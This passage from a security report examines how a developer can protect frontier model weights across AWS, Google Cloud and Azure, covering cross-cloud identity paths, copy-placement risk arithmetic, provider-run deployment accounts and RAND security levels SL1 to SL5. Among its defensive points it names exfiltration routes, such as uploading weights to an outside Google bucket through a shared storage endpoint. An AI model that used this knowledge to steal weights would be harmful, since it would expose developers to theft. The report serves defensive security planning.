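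Tools that look for paths between roles usually cover one provider. With workload identity federation, a role on AWS can use a Google service account without a stored key. AWS's analysis wouldn't cover what that service account can read, and Google's would at most show that the AWS role can use the account, not who can take on that role. To see the whole path, the developer has to combine both sets of permissions in one graph, along with the directory if employees use one login for both clouds.

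AWS and Google Cloud logs use different formats and different names for the same person. To understand a theft that involves both clouds, an analyst has to match the AWS session with the Google one. Blocking the AWS session might not cancel a Google token that the thief already has.

Some controls in Anthropic's products depend on one cloud provider. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, customers of that service can encrypt their data with their own AWS keys but can't register keys from Google Cloud or Azure. API keys and workspaces from an existing Anthropic organization don't carry over either.

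Copying weights between providers also weakens the limits on outgoing data. Google's storage service uses the same web address for all its customers. If the developer opens its AWS network to that address, a thief can upload the weights to their own Google bucket, and the service control policy that blocks outside AWS buckets won't stop the upload. Only one machine should be able to reach Google's storage, and it should run nothing except the program that copies approved files.

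### Three ways to place the copies

A developer that rents from three providers could arrange its weights in three ways:

- **Equal copies everywhere.** Each provider has every model, so any job can run wherever GPUs are free.
- **One home.** The master copies stay with one provider, which does nearly all the work. The others get a released model for a limited time, such as during a busy season.
- **Training on one provider, serving on others.** The training provider keeps the master copies. The other two only serve released models to customers.

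Suppose each copy has a 2% chance a year of being lost to a thief, and a theft from one provider doesn't make another more likely. With three copies, the chance that the developer loses at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)³ = 5.9%

The table assumes that under the one-home design, each of the other two providers has the released model for half the year.

| Design | Chance of losing the unreleased model | Chance of losing the released model |
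|---|---|---|
| Equal copies everywhere | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| One home | 2% | About 4% |
| Training on one, serving on others | 2% | 5.9% |

Real providers won't be equally secure, and the least protected copy matters most. If the yearly risks at three providers were 1%, 1% and 5%, the total risk would be 6.9%. Halving the 5% risk would reduce the total to 4.4%, but halving one of the 1% risks would reduce it only to 6.4%. Even if the other two copies were perfectly safe, the total would still be 5%. Money that a developer spends on securing its AWS accounts does little to protect the weights if a GPU cloud has the same file with weaker controls.

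Equal copies make the best use of scarce GPUs, but they put the most valuable model in three places. The one-home design is the safest of the three designs on these numbers, though it depends on one provider having enough capacity. Separating training from serving keeps the public service out of the organization that holds the next model, so even an administrator of the serving organization couldn't reach that model. However, every release then has to cross between providers, and reinforcement learning can't safely borrow idle inference servers.

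A model may need a different file layout for Google's TPUs than for Amazon's Trainium chips. The developer would then have to test and sign each set of files separately, as with the 4-bit version.

The hypothetical developer's model fits comfortably within one large provider's capacity, so keeping the weights with that provider alone is the sensible choice. A developer that needs several providers for training can't avoid extra copies of unreleased models, but it can keep each training run with one provider and delete the leftover checkpoints when the run ends.

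### When the provider sells access to the model

In the designs above, the developer controls its own accounts at every provider. It gives up much of that control if it lets a cloud provider sell access to the model, because the provider may then run the model in its own accounts.

AWS's *Data protection* says that in each region where Bedrock is available, AWS has one "model deployment account" for each company that supplies models. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the suppliers have no access to them. After a supplier delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the supplier's inference and training software in the accounts. AWS doesn't mention weights in that sentence, but the model can't run without them.

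AWS says the arrangement protects customers, since a supplier that can't enter the account can't read their prompts or the model's answers. Without that access, the supplier also can't inspect the policies covering its own weights or read Bedrock's logs.

If Bedrock served the hypothetical model in ten regions, up to ten deployment accounts would hold a copy. If each account had a 2% yearly chance of having its copy stolen, and the risks were independent, the developer would have an 18% chance of losing the model each year. That estimate is probably too high, because one team runs all ten accounts with the same software, so their risks overlap heavily. One flaw in that software could expose every copy, but the developer would lose the same model whether a thief took one copy or ten.

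The arrangements at Google Cloud and Microsoft vary by product:

| Product | Who runs the model | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS, though requests from older workspaces may go elsewhere |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google | Google Cloud |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Azure |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure |
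| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Azure |

Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* groups Google's service with "partner-operated platforms" and says Google Cloud governs how the service handles data. Google Cloud promises not to share customers' prompts or the model's responses with third parties. It doesn't appear to have made a similar public statement about who can read a partner's weights. Google can process a request to its global endpoint in any region that supports the model, which suggests that the weights are available in many regions.

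Microsoft operates inference for OpenAI's models on Azure, while Anthropic operates it for Claude (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic therefore has more control over who can access the Claude weights on Azure than on Bedrock, although it still depends on Azure's hardware and permission system.

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Azure hosts only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. Foundry customers get the more capable Fable models from Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic doesn't say it did this to send its strongest models to fewer places, and both Bedrock and Google Cloud offer Fable models, though the arrangement resembles such a policy.

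Microsoft also offers managed compute, which puts a model's weights on dedicated virtual machines. Microsoft says the customer manages these machines. This is convenient for open-weight models, but a developer with secret weights should not allow it unless Microsoft can prevent the customer from copying the weights.

### What AWS says about its own staff

AWS has published the most detail about what its employees can do. Bedrock runs models on Mantle, an inference engine that AWS built for "zero operator access". *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, from December 2025, explains that AWS operators cannot sign in to the underlying machines. AWS left out the usual sign-in tools, such as SSH and serial consoles, and manages the machines through automation. Engineers must sign every update to the inference software, and the system verifies the signature before installing the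 update. The services that handle weights must also prove through attestation what software they are running. *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says the design covers all Bedrock models.

The promise in the Mantle post concerns customer data, such as prompts. In a post for government customers, AWS extends it to weights, saying that no operator from AWS or a model provider can access them "during inference". The statement doesn't cover the earlier steps, when AWS receives the weights file, stores it and copies it to each region.

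*Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a mid-2026 AWS post by the company's chief information security officer, Amy Herzog, is less specific. It credits Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights" but is mostly about preventing customers from misusing models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

These descriptions come from AWS, which sells the product. If AWS built it as described, the design is still a meaningful improvement, because a bribed employee who cannot sign in would have to get malicious code into a signed update, which is harder and involves more people than copying a file.

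### What the developer can check

| Question | Weights in accounts the developer rents | Weights in a Bedrock deployment account |
|---|---|---|
| Who has permission to read the files? | Read the policies | Trust AWS |
| Has anyone read them? | Read the logs, and trust the provider to record everything | Trust AWS |
| What software is using them? | Check attestation, on machines that support it | Trust AWS |
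| Did the provider delete old copies? | Delete the files, and trust the provider to erase its disks | Trust AWS |
| Can the provider's staff get around the controls? | Trust the provider | Trust AWS |

The developer can decide which measurements to approve on virtual machines it rents from AWS. In the Bedrock accounts, AWS makes that decision, and it also writes the software and runs the hardware that measures it.

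The developer has the most influence over a provider before it hands over the weights. It could ask for a list of every account and region that will hold a copy, immediate notice of any break-in, deletion when the contract ends, and an outside auditor who can inspect the deployment accounts. An audit covers only a sample of the system at one point in time, but it is better than relying on the provider's description alone.

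The developer could also deliver the weights encrypted and release the key only to machines that pass attestation, so that its own log would record each time a machine loaded the model. AWS hasn't said whether it offers this to Bedrock's suppliers. This arrangement would slow updates, since the developer would have to review each new version of AWS's inference software.

### Availability and secrecy

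Developers have good reasons to use several providers. Anthropic (2026) says its range of platforms gives customers better performance and "greater resilience". Relying on one provider can also delay a product. Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI had to stagger the launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 because it had, in Sam Altman's words, "run out of GPUs". Months later, OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft so that it could buy capacity elsewhere. A developer with several providers can also leave one that raises its prices or has poor security.

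These arguments are about availability, for which the developer needs only one working provider. Secrecy requires every provider that has a copy to keep it safe. Suppose that each of three providers is out of service 2% of the time, independently of the others:

- One provider: 2% of a year, or about 175 hours without service
- Three providers: 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0008% of a year, or about 4 minutes

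If each copy has a 2% yearly risk of theft, the same three copies raise the chance that at least one is stolen from 2% to 5.9%. That added risk may be acceptable for a public service, because customers notice an outage immediately and the released model loses value once a better one replaces it. An unreleased model has no customers, and its training could be paused during most outages, so the extra copies bring much less benefit.

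The developer does need protection against losing the unreleased model altogether, for example if an intruder deletes it. A second provider can help with this if it stores only an encrypted backup and never receives the key. A thief would then have to break into both the second provider and the place that holds the key. If each had an independent 2% yearly risk, the chance of losing both in the same year would be:

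0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%

An external key works on the same principle. The protection lasts only while the backup stays encrypted, so the developer shouldn't run the model from it except in an emergency. The developer should also keep a copy of the key offline. If the main provider held the only copy, an outage there would make the backup unreadable just when the developer needed it.

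## What each RAND security level asks of a cloud layout

RAND's benchmarks for protecting model weights list controls on storage, staff, networks and buildings. They don't specify how many cloud accounts a developer should have, so any match between a RAND requirement and a particular account is an inference. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. RAND offers the benchmarks as a rough guide, not a standard, so a developer that misses one item doesn't automatically drop a level.

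### SL1 and SL2 in ordinary accounts

SL1 is meant to stop amateurs. At this level, RAND accepts encrypted weights in a standard cloud, with access logged and limited to the relevant groups of employees. One account could provide all of this. SL1 also includes single sign-on, because every extra way to log in gives attackers another target. A second sign-in system for the people who handle weights goes against that advice, but it is meant to stop far more capable attackers.

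At SL2, which is meant to stop professional but opportunistic attackers, weights must stay on servers, not laptops. The developer encrypts them with 256-bit keys stored in a key management system. Researchers can copy weights to another server if the same controls apply to the copy. The whole development team can have access if its work requires it. SL2 therefore doesn't require separate accounts for weights or keys, though a log-archive account is a convenient way to meet its rule that nobody can edit the access logs.

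SL2 is stricter than an ordinary cloud login in requiring staff to use a hardware security key for every sensitive action, or at least for any action more than about 60 seconds after their last check. AWS role credentials last at least 15 minutes, so the developer would have to build the extra check into the tools that access the weights.

RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the first level to cover a compromised researcher, one of the two attackers the ten-account layout is mainly designed for.

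### SL3 and the ten accounts

SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. An account layout can contribute most at this level.

| What RAND asks for | What it means for the ten accounts (inference) |
|---|---|
| A few centrally managed copies, perhaps one each for training, research and production | The weights, training, evaluation and inference accounts can hold copies. Keeping them out of the research sandbox is stricter than RAND requires. |
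| A cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud instead of standard AWS | The accounts that hold weights or keys move to such a network. |
| No machines shared with less secure uses or other organizations | These accounts rent whole machines and share no GPU cluster with the sandbox. |
| No access for third-party services | Vendors get no roles in these accounts, and the developer doesn't serve the model from accounts that a provider runs. |
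| Approval of each full copy by several people, including a senior executive | An executive joins the two custody members who approve a release. Automatic copies into the weights account need approval too, perhaps once per run for a fixed number. |

GovCloud is a set of AWS regions for US government agencies and other customers with sensitive data, and its logins are separate from standard AWS logins. Taken literally, RAND's example means that ten accounts in an ordinary AWS region fall short of SL3, however well the developer separates them. Before moving to GovCloud, the developer would need to check whether one of its regions has enough GPUs for the training run.

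RAND also caps the number of people with each type of access:

- 100 people can run their own code on the weights if a limit restricts how much data comes out.
- 50 people can work with the weights freely on an isolated network.
- 20 people can make copies.

If these groups didn't overlap, 170 people would have some form of special access. The strict cap on copying matches the hypothetical developer's target of 20. Of the other 180 researchers, at most 100 could run their own code under an output limit. Those without special access would use ordinary queries.

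Some interfaces are less safe than they look. RAND's example is a program that returns one weight at a time, which a thief could run repeatedly to collect them all. Much of the popular software for debugging and interpretability gives full access to the weights, so it doesn't meet SL3 unless it is modified or run on an isolated network.

SL3 also requires two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. The weights account and the key account would probably count as one layer, because the same AWS permission system protects both and a thief who could forge logins for both teams could open both. Attested key release checks the software as well as the role, but on AWS the same key service does the checking. A limit on outgoing data is a better second layer because it still works when a thief has valid permissions, as long as the people who manage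 permissions can't raise the limit.

An extra account might be useful for a decoy. RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights where no employee has a reason to open it, so that any access triggers an alert. It adds that many experts consider such traps ineffective.

### RAND's output limits and the 0.5 TB copy

RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will take only 4 bits of each weight. The example limits in the table are therefore based on the 0.5 TB version of the hypothetical model.

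| RAND's example | Data out in a year | Share of the 0.5 TB copy | Time to take all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400 KB an hour from one server | 3.5 GB | 0.7% | 143 years |
| SL3: one researcher's quota of 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 2.4% | 42 years |
| SL3: fifty such quotas | 600 GB | 120% | 10 months |
| SL3: 1% of the weights a year | 5 GB | 1% | 100 years |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 25 GB | 5% | 20 years |
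| SL5: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 120% | 10 months |

The SL3 examples are inconsistent. One researcher's quota exceeds the 1% limit, and fifty quotas together would let out 120 times as much data as the limit allows. RAND argues that such a slow theft would be less feasible and less useful. That argument is reasonable for one disloyal researcher, but a malicious software update could give an attacker all fifty accounts at once.

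RAND may also have confused bits and bytes. It says researchers can't read more than about 100 bits a second, but 400 KB an hour is about 111 bytes a second, or nearly 900 bits. A limit of 100 bits a second would allow only 45 KB an hour.

RAND also recommends a large safety margin, because part of a model might still be dangerous and thieves may find better ways to compress the weights. It suggests treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory. For the 2 TB model, that means 200 GB, and 1% is then 2 GB a year, which makes even the limit of 400 KB an hour too loose.

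If 50 researchers shared 2 GB a year, each could take out about 3.3 megabytes a month. That is enough for more than 1,600 charts of 1,000 points each, if the server sends only the numbers. But the raw activations for a single token also take up about 3.3 megabytes, so interpretability researchers would have to do nearly all their analysis on the server. A limit of 0.1 megabytes a second on the evaluation account gives the security team time to notice a theft, but it allows more than 3 TB out a year, far above RAND's figure.

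### SL4 and physical separation

SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers, meaning operations that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. Developers may store weights only in "protected setups", which can be as small as one device or as large as a data center and must be physically separate from everything else. RAND suspects that standard cloud service can't provide this, though a more specialized service might. RAND rules out any cloud that doesn't keep the developer's hardware in at least a separate room.

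Hardware, such as a cable with limited capacity, must restrict how much data can leave each setup. RAND's example is 5% of the weights a year, although it says the right figure needs more research. This SL4 limit is higher than the 1% at SL3, but it covers every connection, including the one to customers, while the SL3 limit covers only researchers who run their own code.

For the 0.5 TB version, 5% a year is about 800 bytes a second. A public service sending out 4 megabytes a second would use up the year's allowance in under two hours. RAND appears to set the limit for each setup, so the developer could spread the service over about 5,000 setups, each with its own copy of the model and at least six GPUs. But a thief who controlled all the setups could take a different part of the model from each and have the whole file in about 35 hours, as quickly as from a single setup with no effective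 limit. The developer would need to limit the total as well, and it is hard to see how a large public service could then meet SL4.

Several other SL4 controls depend on hardware. Logs must reach a separate network through a device that carries data in only one direction, so a log-archive account protected by policies wouldn't be enough. Processors must keep the weights encrypted while using them and resist physical attacks, which GPUs couldn't do when RAND wrote in 2024. SL4 also requires four independent layers, up from two.

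### SL5 and the 2026 draft standard

SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable countries treat as top priorities. RAND allows weights to be stored either on a completely isolated network or in a tamper-proof device that runs the model and can never output its weights. As far as RAND knew, nobody had built such a device. SL5 also requires eight independent security layers. RAND said in 2024 that no developer could yet reach this level, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

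The SL5 limit of 50 GB a month is as loose as the fifty quotas, but people must review and approve everything that leaves, and RAND expects transfers to be rare. The data must leave on devices that each hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights. To steal the 0.5 TB version on 5 GB discs, a thief would have to get 100 discs past the reviewers.

Thiergart and colleagues turn SL5 into a more specific design. Their design puts training, research and internal use of the model on a network that can link several buildings but has no outside connections. "Weight enclaves" within this network hold the weights and run only tested and signed code. Researchers can't write code interactively inside the enclaves.

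Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, but the draft gives no figure and leaves each developer to calculate the limit. To stay under it, a developer might remove the model's written reasoning from its answers, or send out only a plan for an experiment that a weaker model carries out.

In the ten-account layout, the weights account would move into an enclave, along with the weight-loading jobs from the training and evaluation accounts. The research sandbox would join the wider network and lose its internet connection. The inference account would be removed because nothing on the network can be open to the public. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, whose model would be worth more for internal work than as a product.

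Each enclave has to fit in one building, and enclaves can't connect directly over a network. Staff would carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. A single drive could hold the hypothetical model, so staff could manage an occasional release, but an RL run that sends out new weights 144 times a day would have to stay in one building. The draft lists as an open question whether training across several sites could work under this rule.

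The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Some of the hardware needed is still missing. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what AI security work matters most. Protecting weights while they are in use inside processors ranked fourth, and developing a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth.

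### Dedicated hardware from a cloud provider

AWS AI Factories might be the kind of specialized service RAND had in mind. AWS installs its own servers, storage and networking in the customer's data center. Installation takes about three to six months once the building is ready. The equipment can be reserved for one customer. Training and inference stay inside the facility unless the customer connects them to other AWS services. AWS can also agree to employ only local staff with a particular nationality or security clearance.

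This would meet SL3's rule on unshared machines and SL4's demand for a separate room. It leaves other gaps:

- Customers manage the facility through the ordinary AWS console and the permission system of a nearby region. An administrator's stolen login could therefore still change who can read the weights.
- Only AWS staff may operate the equipment. AWS says they can't log in to the host machines or read their memory, but the developer has to take its word for this.
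- AWS describes no hardware limit on outgoing data. The developer might be able to add one where the facility connects to outside networks, but AWS would have to agree.
- The facility depends on a connection to the AWS region, so it can't meet SL5.

An AI Factory therefore brings a developer closer to SL4 in physical security, but account permissions matter as much there as in an ordinary region.

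### The levels developers claim

Developers' published frameworks mostly set targets for future models and don't state which level a company has reached. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a standard called "Security Level 2+", which builds on RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. RAND deals with both groups at SL3, so the new level seems to fall between SL2 and SL3.

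Google DeepMind's 2025 framework went further, assigning Security Level 4 to models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Google DeepMind (2025) described its levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and said some of its own practices might exceed them. The levels are recommendations, so they don't show how secure Google DeepMind's systems are.

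Anthropic originally promised stricter safeguards, including against theft of weights, if a model passed certain capability thresholds. Its February 2026 policy separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that the company's own security must now protect against insiders, which is a stronger aim than that of its earlier ASL-3 standard. For the industry, the policy recommends RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, but this recommendation does not claim that Anthropic has reached SL4.

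There are few independent estimates of which levels developers have reached. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that, as of May 2025, most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4, while some were much further behind. She said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which SL2 forbids. Thiergart leads the SL5 task force and talks to these companies, so she is well placed to judge. But she called it her own estimate, it is about a year and a half old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their security since.

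Developers' safety frameworks are also too vague to support a precise rating. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure companies' written commitments, which the researchers warn may differ from actual practice. The available evidence suggests that leading developers are around SL3, but no published audit confirms this.

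### Where the experts disagree

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed mostly over details at SL3. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL4 and SL5 are therefore much less certain guides to what would work. The most disputed controls were those that would slow research the most.

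The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. RAND's separate caps are a sensible compromise because they severely restrict copying but still let many researchers run experiments. The compromise depends on output limits, which the experts disputed too. Some called them extremely useful and cheap, while others said they would not stop thieves and would badly hamper legitimate work. A developer could get some evidence of the effect on legitimate work by imposing a limit on one research team for a month and recording which tasks it blocked.

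### Where more accounts stop raising the level

Account design can meet most of SL2's requirements and much of SL3's. But SL3 also requires a dedicated network, unshared machines and a second independent security layer, which adding more accounts won't provide.

At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware where security depends on them. An account boundary is software that the provider runs on its own machines, so security can't depend on it, however carefully the developer writes its policies. Accounts would still be useful inside a protected setup to limit the damage from mistakes and insiders, but hardware would have to form the outer boundary.

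A private data center has its own central point of failure in the systems that manage a cluster's servers, firmware and network. An intruder who takes over one of them may be able to spread across the whole cluster, regardless of account permissions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns about these systems and recommends isolating them and protecting them as strictly as anything in the building.

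RAND advises most developers to make one level work well before spending heavily on the next, but to start early on anything that takes years. The hypothetical developer should therefore complete SL3 before adding accounts. It should move the weights to dedicated machines in a suitable region, set a total output limit of about 2 GB a year for researchers who run their own code, and involve an executive in approving copies. If it expects to need SL4 or SL5, it should also start talking to chip makers and data center builders now.
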